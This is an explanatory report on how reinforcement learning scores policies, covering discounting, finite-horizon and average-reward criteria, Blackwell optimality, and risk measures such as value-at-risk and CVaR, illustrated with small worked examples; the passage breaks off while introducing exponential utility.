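# Value-at-risk and other alternatives to expected return for scoring reinforcement learning policies

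## How reinforcement learning scores a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. Comparing the agent's possible ways of behaving, called policies, requires a rule that turns the rewards collected under each one into a single score. The usual score is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Because this is an average, a policy can score well despite a small chance of a very large loss. Risk managers in finance use other scores, such as value-at-risk, which is a quantile near the bad end of the outcomes, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the outcomes at the bad end. Replacing the expected sum with one of these can change which policy scores best. It can also make the algorithms that search for the best policy fail, because most of them rely on properties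 of the average that other scores may lack.

### States, actions and the return

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then gives a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the designer has to include in the state anything from the past that still affects the future.

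Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an example that is useful for checking definitions. Three cells form a column, with an exit above the top cell and another below the bottom cell. The agent can move up or down. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the lower exit and 0 for every other move, and the run ends at either exit.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) follows common usage in calling a policy Markov if its choice depends only on the latest state, and stationary if the rule stays the same over time. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. For expected discounted return, every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary, Markov and deterministic, but this is not guaranteed for other criteria.

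One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards scaled down:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still defines the return this way.

Discounting has two purposes, as *Reinforcement Learning* explains. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also gives earlier rewards more weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the score counts only the immediate reward. At γ = 1, delay doesn't affect the score, so from the middle cell of the column, moving up first and coming back later scores as well as going straight to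 the exit that gives the reward. When the number of steps is fixed in advance (a finite horizon), the sum is finite even at γ = 1.

### The expected return and its recursion

The return is random, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. Two episodes under the same policy can end with very different totals. The standard criterion takes the mean, and the value of a state under a policy π is the mean return from that state onwards:

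V(s) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s]

Computing the expected return directly would mean listing every possible episode with its probability, and the number of episodes grows exponentially with their length. The Bellman recursion makes this list unnecessary.

First, the return splits into the immediate reward plus the discounted sum of later rewards. Factoring γ out of every term after the first gives G₀ = r₀ + γG₁, where G₁ is the return counted from the next step. This is algebra, so it holds in every episode.

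The second is that expectations can be taken one step at a time. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

V(s) = E[r₀ | s₀ = s] + γ E[G₁ | s₀ = s]

and the last term can be worked out in two stages: find the mean of G₁ for each possible next state, then average those means by the probability of reaching each state. Because the process is Markov, and the policy stationary and Markov, the mean of G₁ given the next state s′ is simply V(s′). Writing R(s, a) for the mean immediate reward and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks a in s, the result is

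V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

So one number per state is enough, because the calculation at s uses only the mean of the returns from s′, whatever their distribution.

If a policy in the column of cells flips a fair coin to choose between up and down, and γ = 0.9, the cells' values V₁, V₂ and V₃, from top to bottom, satisfy three linear equations. Half the moves from the top cell end the episode with no reward and half lead to the middle cell, so V₁ = 0.45 V₂. Likewise, V₂ = 0.45 V₁ + 0.45 V₃ and V₃ = 0.5 + 0.45 V₂. Solving them gives values of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67 without simulating any episodes, even though an episode under this policy can last any number of steps.

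*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) gives the recursion for the random return itself. The return from the current state has the same distribution as the reward now plus the return from a randomly drawn next state. This split holds however the distribution is later used. Passing a single number backwards from state to state works for the mean, but must be shown to work for any other summary.

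### Evaluating a policy and searching for the best one

The calculation above is policy evaluation: the policy is fixed and the task is to find its score. Policy optimisation asks for the policy with the highest score, and its recursion replaces the average over the policy's actions by a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In the column the best policy always moves down, and the optimal values from top to bottom are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

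Putting the maximum inside the recursion assumes that the agent can decide what to do in s′ without knowing how it got there, or what would have happened had chance led somewhere else. This holds for the mean. If one continuation has a higher mean than another, adding the same past reward to both preserves their order, which Marthe and colleagues call the translation property. Mixing each of them, in the same proportions, with the same third possibility also preserves their order, which they call the independence property. A criterion can allow an exact recursion for evaluating a policy without having both properties, so it helps to consider evaluating a policy separately from finding the best one.

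Methods for finding a high-scoring policy fall into two broad families. Value-based methods estimate how good states or actions are and derive a policy from those estimates. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in a direction that raises its score.

The oldest value-based methods are forms of dynamic programming, which needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces value iteration to Bellman in 1957 and cites Howard's 1960 work for dynamic programming more generally. Value iteration starts from any guess of the values and repeatedly applies the optimal recursion to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Starting from zero, the column takes three sweeps. The first gives the bottom cell its value of 1, the second gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the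 top cell 0.81. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching, in every state, to the action that looks best under that evaluation. Starting from the coin-flipping policy, one switch gives "always down".

Usually nobody knows the transition probabilities, and the agent has to learn from samples. It can play out whole episodes and average the returns (Monte Carlo estimation), or it can correct its estimate after every step, using its own current estimate of the next state (temporal-difference learning). Q-learning is the best-known method of the second kind. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, the estimated return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move it updates

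Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is a step size. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one built from a single observed step. In Murphy's run on the column, with η = 1, the first episode teaches the agent that moving down from the bottom cell is worth 1. The second episode carries 0.9 to the middle cell, and the third carries 0.81 to the top.

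Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. When a neural network replaces the table, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the estimates can diverge. The data may come from any source, including an older policy, because the update uses the value of the best next action rather than the action the agent actually took.

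Policy gradients take a different route. Let θ stand for the parameters of the policy, for example the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for its expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. What remains is

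∇J(θ) = E[ G₀ × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The agent can estimate this by running episodes, without a model of the environment. Actions from high-return episodes become more likely relative to those from low-return episodes. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, refines the formula by weighting each action only by the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

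These estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, typically an estimate of the state's value, reduces the noise without changing the average. Actor-critic methods learn that estimate alongside the policy, using the Bellman recursion. The basic formula doesn't use the recursion, but it needs complete returns and a policy whose probabilities change smoothly with θ. Policy-gradient methods are therefore natural candidates when a criterion has no usable recursion.

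### The two parts of a criterion

Scoring a policy by its expected discounted return involves two choices. Discounting is a choice about how to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and taking the expectation is a choice about how to reduce the resulting random sum to one number. Any criterion requires both choices, but a designer can change either without changing the other.

Alternatives to discounting rewards over time include adding them up over a fixed number of steps and, for tasks that never end, taking the average reward per step. Poupart's *Lecture 9* (2025), from a university course on reinforcement learning, keeps the discounted sum but lists alternatives to scoring a policy by its mean over chance outcomes. One can subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, use the probability that the sum is at or below some level, or use the value-at-risk. Marthe and colleagues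 call the expectation "just one choice of statistical functional", meaning one rule among many for mapping a distribution to a number.

The mean became the default largely because it is convenient, as the recursion shows. It is also defended on principle by what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. On that view, a designer who dislikes risk should write the dislike into the rewards and leave the criterion alone. *Reinforcement Learning* takes no position, saying that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Writing risk aversion into the rewards is difficult in practice because rewards in an MDP normally attach to single steps, whereas risk aversion concerns the total. A loss of 10 may be harmless after a good run and ruinous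 after a bad one.

The two parts are separate decisions, but they interact. The discount factor γ is often interpreted as making 1 − γ the probability that the interaction stops after each step. Suppose that every step pays 1 and γ = 0.9. The discounted return is then always 10. If the agent instead collects undiscounted rewards and faces a 10% chance of stopping after each step, its mean total is also 10, but one episode in ten ends with a total of 1. Expected return therefore gives both situations the same score, while a criterion sensitive to bad outcomes gives them different scores.

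### Three policies

The distribution of returns that each policy produces often matters more for comparing criteria than the details of the MDP. The following example uses three policies for the same task, with the rewards from each episode already summed into a return.

| Policy | Return | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 for certain | 50 |
| B | 100 with probability 0.92, −300 with probability 0.08 | 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 300 = 68 |
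| C | 90 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.2 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72 |

Expected return ranks C first, B second and A last. B's occasional loss of 300 affects its score only by lowering its mean by 24 points. A fourth policy that returned 68 for certain would tie with B. The loss could grow to 525 before B's score fell to that of A, which never loses anything.

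## Finite horizons, long-run averages and the discount factor

Even in a deterministic task, the best policy can depend on how the criterion combines rewards over time. Suppose that at each step an agent can either tend a field, for a reward of 1, or harvest it, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. A policy only specifies when to harvest, if ever.

### Three ways of adding up the rewards

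A finite-horizon criterion takes the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, T. The best policy tends for T − 1 steps and harvests on the last one, for a total of T + 9. Backward induction finds this policy by starting from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the best expected total when k steps remain, with V₀(s) = 0. Then

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

With one step left, harvesting yields 10 and tending yields 1, so V₁ = 10. With two steps left, tending and then harvesting yields 11, while harvesting immediately yields 10, so V₂ = 11. Each earlier step adds 1 more. The calculation is exact after T rounds, but it gives a separate action for each number of steps left, so the policy has to depend on time. A deterministic policy that doesn't depend on time takes the same action at every step. Over 20 steps, it collects 20 by tending or 10 by harvesting, while the time-dependent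 policy collects 29.

The discounted criterion has no fixed end. Tending for ever scores 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and harvesting at once scores 10. Tending k times and then harvesting scores

(1 − γᵏ) × 1/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × 10

This is a weighted average of the other two scores, so it can't beat both. The best policy is therefore to harvest at once if γ is below 0.9 and never to harvest if it is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, every policy scores 10. The recursion from the previous section becomes V = max(10, 1 + γV). A stationary policy is enough because the agent's options and future rewards are the same however long it has been in the field.

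The average-reward criterion divides the expected sum of rewards over T steps by T and lets T go to infinity. Tending forever averages 1. Harvesting at any point leaves only zero rewards afterwards, which brings the average to 0, so the best policy never harvests. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that the average ignores any return gathered in finite time. For example, harvesting at once earns 10 in total and harvesting after a thousand steps of tending earns 1,010, but both average 0.

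### Time limits in training

Simulated tasks usually have a time limit, after which the environment resets. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argued that how to treat the limit should depend on whether it is part of the task.

If the time limit is part of the task, the score is a finite-horizon sum, and the agent needs the remaining time as part of its input. "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" illustrates this with an agent that starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Each further step in B gives a reward of −1, and the agent can't leave. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this and does best by staying in A. The paper also compares agents with and without the remaining time as input on 19 simulated control tasks, using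 the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. Knowing the time improved performance and stability, and with γ = 1 the agents without it often diverged. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit.

That dive is correct for a timed task but useless for a robot that should keep hopping. When the limit exists only to give the agent more varied experience, the task continues past it, so a learner that updates towards r + γV(s′) should do so at the time limit too, and use r alone only when the task itself has ended. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way on episodes of a few hundred steps (the paper gives 200 in one place and 300 in another), and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from the same change, particularly on the Ant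 and HalfCheetah robots, whose episodes reach the limit more often.

This mistake can reverse the decision in the field example. With γ = 0.95, tending for ever is worth 20 and harvesting is worth 10. Suppose a Q-learning agent already has the right value for harvesting and learns about tending from ten-step episodes in which it only tends. If it treats the time limit as the end of the task, one update in ten leaves out future rewards. The value of tending then settles at 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.55, which is below 10, so the agent harvests at once.

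### The effective horizon

The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which roughly measures how many steps ahead matter to a discounted score. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A harvest is worth ten steps of tending, which is why the best policy changes at an effective horizon of ten. At either value of γ, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so it isn't a sharp cut-off.

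The right value of γ depends on the reason for discounting. If 1 − γ is the probability that the task ends after each step, the environment determines γ. If γ expresses a preference for earlier rewards, it works like an interest rate, and γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11% per step.

Often, though, γ serves only to make learning easier. To guarantee a hundredfold cut in its error, value iteration needs 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Grand-Clément and Petrik also mention that discounting reduces the noise in policy-gradient estimates.

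A discount factor chosen for convenience can change the task. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent can walk five steps to a goal, at costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or stay at the far end forever at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, staying has infinite cost. With discounting, it costs 1/(1 − γ). This is less than the discounted cost of the walk for every γ below about 0.916, so for those values the optimal plan never reaches the goal. The paper's alternative is an explicit action that ends the task at the goal, which keeps the sum finite without discounting.

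### Shorter horizons for inaccurate models

A low discount factor can also help an agent whose performance is judged with a high one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguished the evaluation factor γₑ, which is part of the problem, from the planning factor γ, which the algorithm uses to compute a policy. Their agent estimates a model from data and finds the policy that is best in this model under γ. That policy is then scored in the real environment under γₑ.

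Their argument is about overfitting. For given rewards, consider every policy that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the best action is always the one with the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them looks best only because of errors in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the truly optimal policy is at most

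(γₑ − γ) Rmax / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2 Rmax / (1 − γ)²] × √( log(2 |S| |A| |Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of samples for each state and action. The first term bounds the loss from looking less far ahead, and it vanishes when γ = γₑ. The second bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it falls with more data and rises with γ. Together they suggest an intermediate γ that increases with the amount of data. The bound is too loose to choose γ in practice, because with γₑ = 0.99 no policy can lose more than 100 Rmax, and the first term alone is 98 Rmax at γ = 0.5.

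The experiments are stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γₑ to 0.99. The agent had between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten random actions each. The best planning factor, averaged over the MDPs, was between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the model, came close to the best fixed value at every data size. They found the same pattern in a larger problem, with a planner that samples possible futures from an accurate model. The best search depth was intermediate, and it increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

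It's unclear how far these numbers carry over to other tasks. In the random MDPs, every action can lead to five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice probably fade quickly and a short horizon misses little. In the field example, any planning factor below 0.9 leads to an immediate harvest, which scores 10 instead of 100 with γₑ = 0.99, even if the model is perfect.

### Gain and bias

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes average reward as a natural criterion for continuing tasks, though one that often needs substantially different techniques. A policy's average reward per step is its gain. If the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, the MDP is communicating, and the best gain g is the same from every starting state. It satisfies

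g + h(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

The bias h(s) measures how much the agent gains or loses in total by starting in s, compared with receiving g at every step. Only differences in h affect the choice of action, so one state's bias can be set to zero.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small task. In one state the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 that arrives after five steps. Suppose that both routes take five steps to return to the choice, and that the reward of 2 comes on the fifth. Going right then has a gain of 2/5 = 0.4, and going left has a gain of 1/5 = 0.2. Set h = 0 at the choice. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then nothing for four steps, each of which is 0.4 below the best gain, so the right-hand side of the equation is 1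 − 1.6 = −0.6. For going right it is 0 + (2 − 1.6) = 0.4, which equals g. Under discounting, going left is better whenever 1 > 2γ⁴, that is, for γ below about 0.84.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent can learn gain and bias together. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) traces the basic method, R-learning, to Schwartz. It resembles Q-learning without γ, and subtracts a running estimate of the gain from each reward:

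Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r − g + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

*A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these methods are usually called differential because of the subtraction. The methods start with guesses for both the gain and the values, and improve them together. The paper covers whole distributions, and one could also apply value-at-risk to the long-run distribution of rewards instead of taking its mean.

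Grand-Clément and Petrik list several difficulties with average reward. Applying the recursion repeatedly may not shrink the error, and the recursion may have several solutions. A small change to a policy can also make its average reward jump. In the field, a policy that never harvests averages 1, but one that harvests with probability one in a million at each step averages 0, because it harvests eventually. This jump gives a gradient method no useful direction. No action leads back to the field after a harvest, so the problem isn't communicating, and a single g cannot describe both the field and the state after the harvest.

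### Blackwell optimality

Several policies may have the best gain. One can break the tie by choosing the policies with the best bias, and break any remaining ties with a further sequence of similar quantities. A policy that remains after all these comparisons is Blackwell-optimal. This is equivalent to David Blackwell's 1962 definition, which requires a policy to be optimal under discounting for every γ from some point up to 1.

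Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman recursion is a set of linear equations, so the policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two policies' values are therefore either equal for all γ or equal at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, and any policy that is best from there on is Blackwell-optimal.

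An algorithm can compute a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a nested sequence of |S| + 1 optimality equations, each of which refines the one before. Grand-Clément and Petrik proposed a simpler method that uses what they call the Blackwell discount factor. At any discount factor above this threshold, every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, so any ordinary discounted algorithm can find one. In the field, this threshold is 0.9.

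Their example shows why it isn't enough to know the discount factor from which one particular policy stays optimal. Its three actions are worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. But the third is also worth 1 at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm run at that γ might return it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

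The difficulty is finding this factor without first solving the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper bound that needs no assumptions about the structure of the MDP, only that its rewards and probabilities are fractions. For the field, their formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy at an effective horizon of about 25 billion steps. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, brought the bound down a long way. For an MDP with n states, integer rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities with common denominator M, the effective horizon at the Blackwell discount factor is at most

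1 + 4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ C

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. For the field this gives 121 steps. The true figure is 10.

In some MDPs the horizon is enormous. Allamigeon and colleagues constructed one in which the agent can repeatedly try to get through a chain of states, losing some reward on each attempt. Each link succeeds with probability 1/M and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, and the far end gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states, M = 10 and a loss of 1 per attempt, the Blackwell-optimal policy keeps trying, but this is worthwhile only at effective horizons of more than a billion steps. The example casts doubt on whether a designer should always want Blackwell optimality. It also shows that no single value of γ is high enough for every task.

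Learning adds another problem, because no finite amount of data can show that two policies have exactly equal gains. In an example from *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025), one policy has a gain of 2 and a larger immediate reward, and the other has a gain of 2 + θ for an unknown θ. If θ is exactly zero, the first policy is better because of its immediate reward, but any positive θ makes the second better. The paper's algorithm treats near-ties as ties and tightens the tolerance as data accumulate, so the probability that it recommends a wrong policy tends to zero. It can certify its answer after a finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the first two nested optimality equations, those for gain and bias.

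*Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) has the more modest goal of finding a policy whose gain is within a chosen distance of the best, so exact ties are harmless. Its agent has to learn from a single run without resets. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies the corresponding question for exponential utility.

### The case against discounting with function approximation

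Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong basis for continuing tasks, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre, when the agent cannot represent every policy. Under the usual definition, an optimal policy has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists, but a neural network or other function approximator may be unable to represent it. Among the policies it can represent, one may have a higher value in some states and another in other states. The definition doesn't rank such policies, so there may be no best representable policy.

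Averaging the values over states would give each policy one number, but it requires a choice of weights. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by the starting states, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, but this ranks policies by gain whatever the value of γ. If the state is distributed according to these frequencies now, it will be at every later step, so the expected reward at each step is the gain g and the discounted sum is g/(1 − γ).

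However, Q-learning with a fixed γ doesn't maximise this average. It finds the best action for each state separately, and in the left-or-right task it goes left for every γ below 0.84. Raising γ towards 1 would fix this in principle, but how high γ must be depends on the environment, which is unknown, and most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ rises. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

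The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than its argument supports. Given a fixed distribution over starting states, every policy has an expected discounted return, which policy-gradient methods can maximise. Naik and colleagues accept that this objective could be useful in some applications, so the remaining disagreement is about which tasks it suits. It is reasonable for tasks where early rewards really are worth more, but it poorly suits a data centre that runs for years.

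The long-run average gives each policy a single number only if the policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. Otherwise one policy may have the higher average from some starting states and another from the rest, in which case the average doesn't rank them. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the usual assumption that excludes this, the unichain property, is NP-hard to verify even when the MDP is fully known.

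Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, provide a partial answer for episodic tasks. They train language models that write out their reasoning and receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Questions come from a fixed distribution, so each policy has one score. They prove that any finite set of policies, however restricted, contains a Blackwell-optimal one. The proof again relies on the ranking settling down as γ approaches 1. For γ close to 1, the score is approximately

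p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. The best policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers.

This holds only when γ is high enough. Suppose one policy answers at step 2 and is right 90% of the time, while another is always right but answers at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability. The less accurate policy scores higher for every γ below about 0.93. Ayoub and colleagues report that discounting the reasoning tokens substantially shortened answers on mathematics benchmarks and matched the accuracy of undiscounted training. The threshold depends on the questions and the available policies, so a γ that preserves accuracy on one set of problems may be too low for another.

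## Value-at-risk, CVaR and other summaries of a return distribution

Most alternatives to the mean for summarizing a policy's returns come from finance, where the random quantity is the profit or loss on a portfolio. They apply equally to X, the return of an episode. Finance papers usually report losses as positive numbers, so a value-at-risk of −300 in this report would be 300 in those papers.

### Value-at-risk

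Value-at-risk at level α is the largest number that the return falls below with probability at most α. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

VaR_α(X) = sup { z : P(X < z) ≤ α }

where sup stands for the largest such z. If the return varies smoothly over a range, exactly α of the probability lies below this number. But returns in an MDP often take only a few values, and the cumulative probability then rises in jumps.

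For example, if a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median of the payoff, because at least half of the probability is at or below it and at least half is at or above it. The lower α-quantile, which is the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α, is 0 at α = 0.5. The upper α-quantile, which is the VaR formula above, is 1.

Hau and colleagues use the upper quantile, while Xia and Pan (2025) use the lower one in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*. The two differ only when the cumulative probability equals α over a range of returns. For policy B, which returns −300 with probability 0.08 and 100 otherwise, they differ only at α = 0.08, where the lower quantile is −300 and the upper is 100. Such differences are common with recorded data. For example, with 100 equally likely and distinct outcomes and α = 0.05, the lower quantile is the fifth-worst outcome and the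 upper is the sixth-worst.

VaR is closely related to the probability of missing a target. Xia and Pan prove that, when VaR is defined as the lower quantile, a policy's VaR is above a number z exactly when its return is at or below z with probability less than α. For example, if α = 0.1 and z = 50, the certain return of policy A, then policy B's VaR is above 50 because its return is at or below 50 with probability 0.08. Policy C returns 90 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its return is at or below 50 with probability 0.2 and its VaR is not above 50.

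### Three definitions of CVaR

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst α of cases, which they consider an odd thing to ask about. They propose using the expected loss in those cases instead. This is the conditional value-at-risk, which they call expected shortfall.

The most direct definition averages the quantiles below α:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

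where q_u is the u-quantile. With a few discrete outcomes, this means starting from the worst and collecting probability until the total reaches α, taking only part of the last outcome if necessary. For B at α = 0.1, the tail contains all of the 0.08 at −300 and 0.02 of the 0.92 at 100. The average is (0.08 × (−300) + 0.02 × 100) / 0.1 = −220.

It is tempting to skip the splitting and average every return at or below the VaR. For B this goes badly wrong. Its VaR is 100 and it never returns more than 100, so the shortcut averages the whole distribution and gives 68. Averaging only the returns strictly below the VaR gives −300. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, give an explicit formula that corrects for the excess probability:

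CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) [ E[X × 1(X ≤ q)] − q × (P(X ≤ q) − α) ]

Here q is the α-quantile, and 1(X ≤ q) is 1 if the return is at most q and 0 otherwise. For B this is (68 − 100 × 0.9) / 0.1 = −220 again. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this formula gives the same result with the lower or upper quantile, so CVaR doesn't have the ambiguity that VaR has. It also shows that the shortcut is correct for continuous distributions, which helps explain why the two definitions are easy to confuse.

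CVaR is also the solution of a maximisation problem over a single number z:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[(z − X)⁺] }

where (z − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of z, or 0 if it doesn't. Raising z slightly adds the same amount to the first term, but it also increases the penalty at a rate of P(X < z)/α. Raising z therefore pays until P(X < z) reaches α, so the VaR is a maximiser. For B at α = 0.1, the expression equals 0.2z − 240 for z between −300 and 100, and 680 − 9z above 100. It peaks at z = 100, where it is −220.

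Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this form in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), with a technique that calculates a portfolio's VaR while optimising its CVaR. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), uses linear programming to make large problems practical. The form is also useful for policies because, for a fixed z, it contains only an ordinary expectation.

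A third definition treats the stated probabilities as unreliable. Suppose outcome i has return xᵢ and stated probability pᵢ, but its true probability could be up to 1/α times as large. CVaR is the lowest mean that this allows:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

At α = 0.1, the probability of B's loss can grow from 0.08 to 0.8. That leaves 0.2 for the return of 100, so the mean is −240 + 20 = −220. The definitions agree because the lowest mean comes from putting as much weight as the limits permit on the worst outcomes, those in the tail. A policy with a high CVaR therefore has a high mean even if the probabilities are wrong in an unfavourable way, within these limits.

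### How the three policies compare

| Policy | Mean | VaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50 for certain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B: 100 with probability 0.92, −300 with 0.08 | 68 | 100 | −220 |
| C: 90 with probability 0.8, 0 with 0.2 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

C has the highest mean, B the highest VaR and A the highest CVaR. B's loss of 300 doesn't affect its VaR, which is the best return in the worst tenth of cases. The loss has a probability of only 0.08, so that tenth also includes some returns of 100. The VaR would still be 100 if the loss were three million. Acerbi and Tasche likewise point out that two portfolios can have the same VaR but very different losses beyond it.

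This is more serious for a search algorithm than for someone reading a report. An algorithm that maximises VaR at α = 0.1 will accept a change that raises B's usual return from 100 to 101 and its occasional loss from 300 to 3,000. The probability of the loss affects VaR only when it crosses α. If it rose from 0.08 to 0.11, B's VaR would fall from 100 to −300.

The ranking also depends on α. By VaR, A is best below α = 0.08 and B is best from there on. C has the highest mean but never ranks first by VaR at any α below 1, because its 90 is less than B's 100. By CVaR, A is best below α = 0.45, C is best above it, and B never ranks first. CVaR changes continuously with α, so the two leading scores are almost equal near 0.45, whereas B's VaR jumps by 400 at 0.08.

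CVaR at a small α leaves out most of the distribution. A policy that returned 0 in a tenth of episodes and a million in the rest would have the same CVaR at α = 0.1 as C, and a lower one than A. This ranking is reasonable if bad episodes are the only concern, but few designers would want it without qualification.

### Variance, thresholds, exponentials and weighted quantiles

A variance penalty scores a policy by its mean return minus c times the variance of its return, where c sets the strength of the penalty. This is simple, but it penalizes returns above the mean as well as those below it. With c = 0.02, a policy that always returns 50 scores 50. A policy that returns 50 with probability 0.9 and 150 with probability 0.1 never does worse, but its mean is 60 and its variance is 900, so it scores 42.

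Threshold probability is the chance that the return reaches a target. It suits tasks with a natural pass mark, such as finishing before a battery runs out. Like VaR, it doesn't depend on how far a failing return falls short. The choice of target can determine which policy scores best. A is most likely to return at least 50, while B is most likely to return at least 60.

Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, scores a policy by

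(1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]

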